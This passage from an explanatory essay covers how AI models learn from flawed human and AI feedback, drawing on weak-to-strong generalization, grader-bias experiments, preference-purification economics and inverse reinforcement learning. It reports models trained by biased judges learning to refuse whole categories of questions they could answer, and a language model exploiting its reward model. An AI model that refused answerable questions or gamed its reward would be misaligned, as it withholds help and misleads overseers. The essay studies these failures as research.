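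### Drawing on what the model already knows

A large model can also outdo its teacher by using knowledge it gained elsewhere. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project that OpenAI first released in 2023, had a small language model stand in for human raters. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Their measure of success compares the large model with its weak supervisor and with a ceiling, the same large model trained on correct labels:

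gap recovered = (large model − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the large model 75% and the ceiling 90%, the large model has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

In experiments by Burns and colleagues, large models almost always beat the smaller models that supervised them. On 22 language tasks, the largest model trained by the smallest supervisor recovered about 25% of the gap between that supervisor and a large model trained on correct labels. Recovery rose to nearly 80% when the training also reinforced the large model's own confident answers. In reward modeling, large models recovered only about 10% of the gap. The "correct" labels there were people's comparisons of ChatGPT responses, so even a full recovery would have meant only that the model predicted raters well.

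In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues compared kinds of error directly, using simple classifiers for science questions. The supervisor used some of the features available to the student (the model learning from it), so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it improved on the supervisor very little. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did much better than its labels. They also added random flips to a weak supervisor's labels. Like Goldberg's models, the student removed the noise but kept the bias, reaching only about the accuracy the supervisor had without the flips.

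Large models may be especially good at learning human biases because they have read so much human writing. To simulate this, Burns and colleagues added the supervisor's answer to every prompt, so the model could easily copy it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost nothing.

### How a small bias grows

Random errors largely cancel in training because an error on one response doesn't predict the error on the next. A systematic error varies with some feature of the response, such as its length, so a reward model can learn it just as it learns a real preference, and optimization then enlarges the error.

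Suppose raters add 0.2 points for every extra 100 words, regardless of content, and usually compare responses that differ by 100 words in length and by one point in quality. The length bonus rarely changes which response they prefer, and the reward model predicts their choices well. But a language model trained against that reward model can gain two points by writing 1,000 extra words, perhaps more than it could gain by improving the content.

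*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) traced this kind of inheritance through 814 training runs. Yue and Vance trained a Llama model and a Qwen model, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering scored better on average only if the model was more likely right than wrong. Each run used 750 questions for training and about as many new ones for testing. The grader was an answer key or, in many runs, an LLM judge that saw only the question and the answer.

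At its default setting, the main judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted 35% of the untrained model's answers.

A grader's errors about individual answers barely spread to new questions. One artificial grader accepted a random 35% of possible wrong answers. By the end of training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the wrong answers its student model gave to the training questions, because the student had memorized which wrong answers the grader accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of the student's wrong answers, as chance would produce.

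The judge's errors on a few questions of one kind affected Llama's answers to other questions of that kind. Seventeen of the training questions were about the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the main judge, at its strictest setting, rejected eleven of the twelve. After training, Llama replied "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously got right, none of which had appeared in training. Training had not erased the answers, since Llama named the right capital in 94% of these cases when Yue and Vance blocked that reply.

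To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve answers. Llama refused 31% of the unseen capitals when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four and 97% when it rejected all twelve.

The trained models also treated former and present-day states more differently than their judges did. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama model trained with that judge refused to name 89% of the capitals of former states but only 5% of those of present-day states.

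Taking a majority vote of five judges did not help. It still removed 85% to 95% of the category, because the judges mostly rejected the same correct answers. Strict judges changed which questions the models refused, but a developer would not have noticed this from the usual totals. Models trained with strict judges refused to give about 26 known answers per 100 new questions, and so did models trained with equally many random rejections.

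Errors spread randomly across topics can still do damage if they all favor the same behavior. On one dataset, the answer key was too narrow and rejected 37% to 39% of correct answers across all kinds of question. Llama learned to refuse 70% of new questions and scored slightly lower than before training. Each error favored refusing over answering, so the errors did not cancel out as random flips between two responses would.

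These experiments used short factual answers and fairly small models. When Yue and Vance tried a task about refusing requests, the judges' mistakes did not cluster in categories, so it is uncertain how far blind spots spread in open-ended writing. Their graders were also programs, not people, but training responds only to the pattern of rewards, and people whose mistakes cluster by topic would produce the same kind of pattern.

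The runs also show that, in this task at least, most of the improvement came from the student's own knowledge, as Burns and colleagues had supposed for students that surpass their teachers. A model trained with the answer key was no better at choosing which new questions to answer than its untrained version was when it sampled 32 answers and abstained where they disagreed most. The grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. When Yue and Vance replaced the grader with the untrained model's most common answer, the reward on new questions was within 0.2 points out of 100 of what the answer key gave. This substitute works for questions about capitals, but a model's most common answer doesn't show whether a particular overseer likes short replies.

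### Correcting an AI teacher with a few human labels

Human labels are expensive and AI labels are cheap, so developers often use many AI labels and a few human ones. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, propose a way to combine them. At each training step, their method computes three possible adjustments to the model. The human labels suggest the adjustment h. The AI teacher's labels on the same items suggest t, and its labels on a much larger pool of items suggest T. The method then mixes them:

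adjustment = a·h + b·T + (1 − a − b)·t

Earlier methods set a to 1, which turns the formula into h + b·(T − t). Since t and T come from the same teacher, its bias cancels out of the difference. The result is right on average but noisy, because h depends on so few labels. With a smaller a, a share 1 − a of the teacher's bias gets in, but the noise shrinks. When the pool of AI labels is very large, the best compromise is

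a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the teacher's bias, n is the number of human labels in the step, and S is the part of each human label's noise that the teacher's labels cannot help remove. If B² is 2, S is 100 and n is 50, then S/n is also 2 and a is 0.5. The mean squared error is then 1, half of what the best unbiased method would leave. With 500 human labels, a rises to 0.91 and the human labels take over.

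Frankel and colleagues tested ABC-Align on a public preference dataset, keeping the human labels for 5% of the comparisons and using labels from AI teachers for the rest. Training on the human labels alone gave a reward model that was 66% accurate on new comparisons. With a teacher that agreed with the human labels 82% of the time, pooling all the labels gave 71%, an earlier unbiased method gave 72%, and ABC-Align gave 76%. With a teacher that agreed only 66% of the time, pooling gave 64%, less than training on the human labels alone, while ABC-Align gave 73%.

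Oddly, ABC-Align reached 71% even with an untrained teacher that agreed with people exactly half the time. Labels from such a teacher carry no information about what people prefer, so some of the method's advantage presumably comes from steadier training rather than better use of the AI labels.

Biased judges can be useful without retraining. Li (2026) points out in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* that a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70%, once someone has noticed and reversed its votes. In one test with 174 reward models, combining all of them gave more reliable probabilities than using only the five most accurate. But Li's proof assumes that judges err independently, and the judges that shared a blind spot about former states did not.

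Li's method also needs items with known correct answers. Frankel and colleagues use human labels as the correct answers, so their method corrects an AI teacher only where the teacher disagrees with those labels. If the human labelers favor longer answers, the corrected model will too.

### Stopping to ask the expert again

Human labels collected before training cover only the responses that existed then. As a language model learns to score well, it produces different responses, and the reward model's mistakes on these new responses go unnoticed. Ye and Benton (2026) tried to address this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained against a cheap reward model until an expert's opinion of the results began to fall, then collected new feedback from the expert, updated the reward model and continued training.

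A stronger language model took the place of a human expert. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI alignment research. Success was measured as a percentage of the improvement that training directly on the expert's scores would bring. Training against an unimproved reward model achieved 8% of that improvement for stories and 39% for research plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

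Updating only the reward model's instructions helped little. Rubrics based on the expert's comments recovered about 35% of the improvement in both settings, which for research plans was no better than the starting point, and later rounds of feedback added almost nothing. Retraining the reward model on the expert's full written assessments recovered all of the improvement for research plans with a tenth of the expert feedback that direct training needed, and about 80% for stories with as little as a twentieth. Ye and Benton collected new feedback at fixed intervals rather than waiting for the scores to fall.

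When Ye and Benton trained the story reward model on the expert's numerical scores without the written reasons, the language model began exploiting it within 200 steps after every update. A score of 60 for a long story does not show whether the expert liked the length or the plot, but a written comment may. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and their stand-in for the expert may be more consistent than human experts. Fresh feedback also cannot correct mistakes that the expert makes every time.

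### How far the result about experts carries over

Language models trained on a judge's verdicts filter out random error, as Goldberg's formula did for clinicians, but two differences make inherited bias more dangerous. First, language models are more flexible. Goldberg's formula had only 11 weights, so it could not have learned a special rule for a rare kind of patient, whereas a language model learned to refuse a whole category from a few verdicts among 750. This flexibility lets modern models keep more of what a judge knows, but also more of the judge's mistakes. Second, training changes a language model's responses to raise their scores, whereas Goldberg's patients did not change in response to the formula.

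The lack of a criterion is harder to fix. When researchers use the majority in its place, every dissenting rater counts as wrong, and a model can appear to beat people without correcting anything. In the earlier example, two raters can agree 73% of the time either because 84% of people firmly prefer one response or because everyone prefers the same response but picks the other by mistake 16% of the time. In both cases, a model that always picks the majority's response agrees with a random rater 84% of the time, 11 points more than two raters agree with each other. That advantage comes from removing error only if the dissenters made mistakes.

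## What an overseer wants, as distinct from what the overseer says once

Whether a dissenting rater has made a mistake depends on what the rater wants, and a single answer is only evidence of that. The argument for letting a model correct the answer runs as follows:

1. An overseer's answers are a stable policy plus random error.
2. The stable policy is what the overseer wants.
3. A model fitted to the answers recovers the policy.
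4. So the model serves the overseer better than the answers do.

Goldberg could skip most of this reasoning because he had the patients' diagnoses. Preferences usually have no such outcome to check against, so the conclusion about them depends on its premises.

### What each premise requires

The first premise treats each answer as a sum:

answer = policy(case) + error

Averaging removes the error only if the error averages zero for every kind of case and the policy stays the same while the developer collects answers. Asking a question twice doesn't show whether either condition holds. The people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* who switched their answers on 32% of comparisons after three days may have made mistakes on one of the two days, or they may have changed their minds.

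A stable policy can also include habits the rater would reject. A rater who always scores confident answers higher, without noticing, has a policy of rewarding confidence but may not want to reward it. Finding such faults requires an independent record of what the rater wants.

To recover the policy, a model needs the information the overseer used, a form that can express the policy, and enough examples of unusual cases. The model that overrated the horse with the broken leg didn't have the information the overseer used.

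Even if all three premises hold, the model is closer to the policy only on average, and may not be closer in the case at hand. An overseer may also care about who decides, and would then rather make their own mistakes than defer to a model that is right slightly more often.

### Four meanings of "what the overseer wants"

The second premise can mean at least four things, depending on what counts as the overseer's wish:

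- the single answer the overseer gave
- the average answer the overseer would give to the same question over many occasions
- the answer that follows from the overseer's stated principles
- the overseer's considered preference, which is what they would choose after seeing the relevant facts and their own inconsistencies and having time to think

The three invented raters show how these differ. Ben dislikes long answers but approves one for a user whose mother has just died. For six weeks, Ana gave 8 out of 10 to answers that opened by praising the question. She changed her mind when she noticed that every question got the same praise, and for the past two weeks she has given such answers a 4. Cara prefers careful answers, but when she is tired late in a shift, she tends to pick whichever response is quicker to read.

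| | Ben's exception | Ana's change of mind | Cara's tiredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Keeps it | Depends on the date of the answer | Treats it as a preference |
| Average over occasions | Keeps it if the average covers only this case | Mixes the old view with the new | Depends on how often she is tired |
| Stated principles | Loses it, unless he wrote it down | Depends on when she stated them | Corrects for it |
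| Considered preference | Keeps it | Follows the new view | Corrects for it |

Smoothing comes closest to the average over occasions. If Ana rates the same number of answers each week, her average is (6 × 8 + 2 × 4) / 8, or 7. She has never given that score, and it is closer to the 8 she has abandoned than to the 4 she gives now.

For Cara, the result depends on how many of her ratings come late in a shift. Suppose she picks the careful response 90% of the time when fresh and 30% when tired. If a quarter of her ratings come late, she picks it 75% of the time overall, and a model that follows her majority choice matches what she wants. If three quarters come late, she picks it 45% of the time, and the model learns to favor quick reads instead. Tiredness always shifts her choices in the same direction, so it acts as a bias.

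Averaging repeated judgments of the same case should preserve Ben's exception, since he would approve the long answer every time he saw that grieving user. But datasets rarely repeat a case often enough to average over it, so a model averages over cases that look alike. If one user in a thousand is grieving and the model hasn't learned to treat such users differently, Ben's exception looks like a mistake in applying his rule about length.

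Fatigue doesn't change a stated principle, as it can a rater's judgments, and a developer can put the principle into a guideline for raters or a prompt for an LLM judge. But a principle is also something the overseer said once. Ben was thinking of ordinary questions when he wrote "shorter is better", and he would probably amend the rule if he saw the conflict.

The considered preference gives the right result in all three cases, as expected, because calling Ben's exception sound and Cara's tiredness a distortion is already a guess about what they would think on reflection. But nobody observes a considered preference directly. It may not even be unique, if people construct their preferences while answering and Ana's conclusion depends on which facts she sees first.

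### Setting mistaken choices aside

Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to judge whether a policy makes those people better off. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who had been given the mug, wanted $7.12 to part with it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, point out that this gap looks irrational, but that we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

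*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule for such cases. Roughly, option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. Someone with both of those valuations would choose the mug over $2 in either situation, and $8 over the mug, so the rule ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $2. At $5, the person takes the money in one situation and keeps the mug in the other, so the rule gives no ranking. The rule never overrules a choice, but it would leave at least 32% of the pairs unranked for the people who repeated comparisons after three days.

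To settle more cases, Bernheim and Rangel suggest deleting "suspect" choices. Infante and colleagues explain that a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out a decision. Cara's late ratings would qualify, and the evidence would be the time she gave them, not their disagreement with her other ratings. A filter that drops outliers does rely on disagreement, so it would drop Ben's exception even though nothing impaired Ben. Deleting suspect choices would leave both sets of Ana's ratings in place, and a developer would need another reason to prefer the recent ones.

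Other economists correct the choices themselves. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagined a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical medical risks, but the answers contradict one another. The economists proposed fitting the answers with a model that includes two distortions, a tendency to misjudge probabilities and a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The physician then removes the distortions from the model and uses the corrected version to choose the treatment. This corrects more than Goldberg's models did, which removed a clinician's inconsistency but kept the clinician's weights.

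Infante and colleagues call this general approach preference purification. They object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, whose true preferences would emerge if the errors were removed. In their main example, Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and picks whichever is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, intelligence, memory and self-control. Purification assumes that SuperReasoner would choose the same food whichever was at the front.

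But SuperReasoner may know everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake and still find that neither is better overall. He could then choose either one on impulse without being irrational. If rationality required him to have a fixed ranking, he would have to make one up, and we couldn't learn what Joe wants from it.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has presumably made a mistake, because price ranks the options objectively. There is no such ranking for cake and fruit, or for many pairs of chatbot responses.

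They also raise the question of which choices count as the same. Joe isn't being inconsistent if he sees "the cake at the front" and "the cake at the back" as different options. Similarly, Ben's ratings conflict if he is rating "a long answer" each time, but not if he is rating a long answer to someone in mourning and a long answer about a spreadsheet.

Bernheim, who defends purification, describes the framework he developed with Rangel as defining welfare directly by choice, without reference to underlying objectives. On that reading, people don't need coherent inner preferences, because the framework gives no ranking where their choices conflict. This seems a good defense of the basic rule. It helps less with deleting suspect choices, since someone must decide which conditions count as impairment. It doesn't help the physician at all, because the physician's corrected model has to assume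 what an undistorted patient would be like. Bernheim later wrote in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that he no longer agreed with all of his earlier positions.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had also defended purification, but he treats satisfied preferences only as evidence of a person's well-being, not as what it consists of. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge in *'On the Econ within'* that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they attack. His version does not need a hidden set of true preferences, but it aims at what is good for people. An AI system that adopted it would pursue the overseer's welfare, which may differ from what the overseer wants.

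*The econ within or the econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Purified preferences can then be defined as ones that fit together, without assuming an inner agent whose reasoning would produce them. But inconsistent attitudes can usually be made to fit together in more than one way. Someone who values a mug at both $3.12 and $7.12 could become consistent by adopting either figure.

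*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the disagreement to two principles for working out what is good for a person. One requires an answer that doesn't depend on context, and the other gives authority to the person's own choices. Joe's choices change with the layout of the counter, so an analyst can't fully satisfy both principles for him.

### Letting people settle their own conflicts

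Researchers can show people where their choices conflict and let them decide which ones are mistakes, instead of guessing. The statistician Leonard Savage did this with his own choices in 1954. He considered four gambles, which the table shows as prizes for 100 numbered lottery tickets.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
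| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and Savage did too at first. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, and tickets 1 to 11 pay the same in Gamble 1 as in Gamble 3, and in Gamble 2 as in Gamble 4. Savage decided that tickets 12 to 100 should not matter, switched to Gamble 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Based on the table alone, he would have been equally justified in keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2.

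In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied this kind of reflection in a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University.

1. Participants saw a series of rules for choosing between lotteries. For each one, they decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves. Six were standard principles of rational choice. Six were their opposites, which tested whether people would accept any rule they saw, and another six were meaningless.
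2. Participants made 33 choices between lotteries, most of them taken from studies in which people had broken the standard rules.
3. Each time a participant's choices broke a rule they had accepted, the screen showed the rule and the choices side by side. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any of these decisions could determine a participant's pay, so participants had a reason to take them seriously. On average, 85% accepted each standard rule and 11% accepted its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck consider 85% high, because people generally dislike having choices made for them. But people who accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not accepted it, a difference that chance could explain.

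The next table shows what people did about the 468 conflicts with standard rules and the 124 conflicts with opposites. Rows don't always add up to 100%, because of rounding and because a few people changed their choices without resolving the conflict, or changed their choices and dropped the rule.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
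| If A is the choice from A, B and C, choose A over B | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If A beats B and B beats C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change to a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep the same preference after mixing both lotteries with a third | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with better chances of higher prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
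| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the 47% as mistaken choices because people had more information when they revised than when they first chose. The top row is the closest case to a rater who answers the same comparison differently on two days, and in that row almost everyone who resolved the conflict changed a choice. This supports the idea that people want to be consistent, but a model can't infer from it which of the two answers they would keep.

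A system that always enforced the stated rule would have agreed with participants in 47% of conflicts and contradicted them in 13%. The 37% left unresolved are hard to interpret. People left 31% of their first conflicts unresolved and 40% of their last, which may reflect fatigue, though the difference could be due to chance. The increase was much clearer in a version where choosing for oneself cost $1. People accepted more rules there, so they faced more conflicts, and the share left unresolved rose from 33% to 65%. A rater who lets an answer stand may likewise be tired of reviewing answers.

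Some evidence also suggests that people defer to whatever rule is on the screen. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online version with 500 people, using the rule about mixing lotteries. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. People who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to give up their choices as the standard rule, while those who scored above average did the two about equally often.

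In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People clearly changed their choices more often for a rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases: the rule about choosing from A, B and C, and the rule that A should beat C. The rule about making the same choice every time was not one of the two, but only seven conflicts involved its opposite, too few for a useful comparison.

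Bayle and colleagues then repeated the experiment online with 451 people, using the rule about A, B and C. On average, people changed 21% of their violations to follow the rule, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the laboratory, the figures were about 71% and 17%. The effect was still present online, but most people left their choices unchanged. Half of the online participants had also accepted the opposite rule, so many of them may not have understood the rules or paid much attention.

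Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached a nearly opposite conclusion with a modified design. They left out the absurd opposite rules, which they worried had made the standard rules look better than they were. They also used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one pair, the first lottery had slightly better chances overall, but there was a 20% chance that it would pay nothing while the second paid €30. Someone who would hate to have missed the €30 could sensibly choose the second. For each rule, participants reviewed all their relevant choices together, including those that had followed the rule.

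Herweg and colleagues examined one response pattern per person for each of four rules, among 237 participants. About a quarter of the patterns were violations they could classify clearly, and they judged 70% of these intentional and 30% mistakes. They called a violation intentional if the person broke the rule, did not want it at the end and still had choices that broke it. This label also covers people who never wanted the rule and didn't bother to change anything, so the 70% is probably too high. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had accepted a rule, which left out those most likely to break it on purpose.

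Together, the experiments suggest that people often want to correct a simple inconsistency once they see it, but stand by many violations when they have a reason for them. A developer could use the same procedure with raters, showing Ben his rule about length beside his approval of the long answer and letting him change either. But the procedure takes time, and tired raters may skip it.

### Predicting the answer after more thought

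If careful judgments take too long to collect in large numbers, a model might learn to predict them from quick ones. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, from a joint project of Oxford researchers and the research organization Ought. They argued that building AI systems to imitate human decisions is promising only if people have thought about those decisions. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the work as practice for training fast systems to predict the judgments people would reach with more and more help.

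More than 800 volunteers gave about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In one, they estimated, without looking anything up, whether a statement about quantities was true, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms." In the other, they judged whether a politician's claim was true and could search the web. For the estimates, each person gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another minute to revise it, then another three minutes. For the political claims, the three periods were 30 seconds, 90 seconds and six minutes.

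The models had to predict a particular person's final, slow judgment on a particular question. They were scored by the mean squared error between the predicted and actual probabilities. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138 on the estimates. The best model reduced this to 0.098 when trained on all the slow judgments in the training data. With only about 3% of them, its error was 0.114, so it kept 60% of the improvement. On the political claims, the best result was only 0.123, compared with 0.137 for always predicting 50%.

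Evans and colleagues also tried a "clairvoyant" model that always predicted the true answer with full confidence. Its error was 0.216 on the estimates and 0.242 on the political claims, much worse than predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong even after several minutes. A model that gives the right answer can therefore still predict poorly what a particular person will conclude.

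Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset had serious problems. People's slow judgments were more accurate than their fast ones, but by less than expected, so there was little change to predict. Half of the volunteers answered five questions or fewer on each task, which made differences between people hard to tell from noise. The language models of the time also learned little from the wording of fewer than 2,500 questions per task. Today's models can read such questions far better, but they would still need enough slow judgments from each person to learn how that person's judgments differ from other people's.

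The best model ignored who was answering. It pooled everyone's judgments on a question and predicted the same slow judgment for all of them. That does little harm when the question is how much a whale weighs, but for Ben it would replace his considered view of a long answer with the crowd's. Evans and colleagues had planned a third task that depended more on the individual, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part for the results to be usable.

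## Whether errors can be separated from preferences using choices alone

Slow judgments are expensive to collect, so a developer would rather find the mistakes in the quick answers that raters have already given. A system that watched enough of Ben's choices might seem able to work out both what he wants and where he goes wrong. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), proved that the choices alone are not enough. (This is Stuart Armstrong, not the forecasting researcher.)

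Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a person's goals from behavior. One way to model the person is as a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a "planner", which turns those scores into actions. The planner contains all of the person's biases and lapses. An observer sees the actions but not the reward function or the planner.

### Four readings of the same choices

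Suppose Ben chooses between a short and a long answer for each of three prompts. The table shows his choices and four sets of scores that could have produced them, with the short answer's score first.

| Prompt | Ben chooses | Rational | Anti-rational | Indifferent | Rule with a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quick fact | Short | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A spreadsheet problem | Short | 1, 0 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
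| A message from someone in mourning | Long | 0, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

A rational Ben picks the answer with the higher score, and an anti-rational Ben picks the one with the lower score. An indifferent Ben doesn't care about any of the answers, and his planner is a list of the choices he makes. In the last column, Ben always wants short answers but lapses when he feels sorry for someone.

Mindermann and Armstrong show how to read any behavior as rational, anti-rational or indifferent. They prove that any reward function can produce any behavior if paired with the right planner, so the behavior can also be read as containing a lapse. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and output the behavior directly.

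Each reading of Ben's choices implies that the assistant should behave differently. If Ben is rational, the person in mourning should get a long answer. If he had a lapse, that person should get a short one, and a model that treats the exception as an error better reflects what he wants. If he is anti-rational, the assistant should reverse all three choices.

Watching Ben for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything he will do. Asking him doesn't help in principle either, because his answers are also behavior, and an anti-rational Ben would say the opposite of what he wants.

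The possible loss is large. If scores run from −1 to 1, a system choosing between two answers can lose up to 2 points. A system that knows nothing about the scores can limit its worst expected loss to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't do better. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to extend this result to long sequences of actions, showing that whatever the system does, some reward function that fits the person's behavior would make its loss at least half of the largest possible.

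### Why simplicity doesn't help

Scientists often choose the simplest of the theories that fit the data equally well, and the anti-rational reading looks contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Running a planner on its reward function gives back the person's choices. A program for any correct reading therefore contains a program for the choices, so it can't be much shorter than one.
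2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings need only the choices and a few extra lines of code. All three are therefore about as short as a reading can be.
3. Anyone can take the true reading, put a minus sign in front of the scores and another inside the planner, and get the same behavior from a program of almost the same length. The person in this new reading wants the exact opposite.

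The result depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that a single symbol stands for the true reading, so Mindermann and Armstrong consider only languages in which steps such as adding a minus sign are short to write.

They also argue, but don't prove, that the true reading is much longer than the three artificial ones because it has to describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. People's opinions about rationality don't simplify the account, because they vary too. When psychologists asked about choices like Savage's four gambles, people disagreed about which were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

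Yet people infer one another's wishes every day and often agree on what those wishes are. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share beliefs about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it, and that these "normative assumptions" can't be learned from observation alone.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had reached a related conclusion in 2015. He argued that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations, finding even a reasonable approximation of what the person wants would still be an open problem. More data and better algorithms improve predictions, but a perfect prediction of a person includes the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a system needs an error model, which Christiano calls "the main affair", to specify which parts of the behavior to discard.

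The methods in earlier sections all have an error model. Goldberg's formulas discard as error whatever a weighted sum of test scores can't reproduce, and the Bradley-Terry formula treats votes against the higher-scoring response as chance. Christiano thinks such simple assumptions can work for a narrow task, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He expects a realistic model of human error to be about as hard to write as a complete model of human behavior.

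### Asking the same question twice

Mathematical psychologists have a modest error model that needs only repeated answers as additional data. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic developed the basic idea in 1971, and *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) sets out a current version. A researcher asks each person the same question twice in one session, with many other questions in between. The model assumes that each person has a true preference that lasts for the session, that each answer departs from it with probability e, which is below one half, and that errors are independent.

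A person's two answers differ only if exactly one of them is an error:

P(answers differ) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

The preference itself has dropped out, so the researcher can estimate the error rate without knowing what anyone wants. If 18% of people give two different answers, e is 0.10. The next step is to correct the vote. If p is the share of people who truly prefer A, then

share of answers for A = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

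If 66% of answers favor A, then 0.66 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), and p is 0.70. The table shows what the model implies for 1,000 people.

| Two answers | People who prefer A | People who prefer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 567 | 3 | 570 |
| One of each | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| B both times | 7 | 243 | 250 |

In this example, most dissenting votes reflect a real preference. About 79% of single votes for B come from people who prefer B, and 97% of the people who choose B twice prefer it.

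Repeated answers also show whether the raters in the earlier example, who agree with each other 73% of the time, are making mistakes or firmly disagree. Only raters who make mistakes will contradict themselves, and they will do so on 27% of repeated questions.

The equation 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 has another solution, e = 0.90. People would then nearly always choose the response they like less, and only 30% would prefer A. This is the anti-rational reading again. Birnbaum excludes it by assuming that e is below one half, which is a normative assumption in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense. The assumption is very plausible, but no number of repeated choices could establish it.

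The assumption that both groups make errors at the same rate is less safe. The same data imply that 54% of people prefer A if only those who prefer B make errors, and 76% if only those who prefer A do. Asking one question twice can't distinguish these cases. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) allows the error rate to depend on the true preference, but it requires at least two related questions, each asked twice. That gives 16 possible patterns of answers, enough to estimate four error rates and still test the model.

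Birnbaum's simpler version is also testable, because it predicts that people will switch from A to B as often as from B to A. If many more people switched in one direction, the model would fail, perhaps because people were learning or getting tired. The two answers must also come from the same session, or a change of mind will count as an error. In experiments Birnbaum describes, 18 of 136 people reversed all 20 of their choices between two blocks of questions at least once. Independent errors would almost never cause a complete reversal, so these people had probably changed their preferences.

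### Errors that repeat

Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca tested whether errors could explain a well-known violation of the standard theory of rational choice. They reanalyzed the answers of 107 people who had each made two choices between urns of 100 marbles, where the color of a randomly drawn marble decides the prize.

| | Safer urn | Riskier urn |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 20 marbles pay $48, 80 pay $4 | 10 marbles pay $96, 90 pay $4 |
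| Second choice | 80 marbles pay $96, 20 pay $48 | 90 marbles pay $96, 10 pay $4 |

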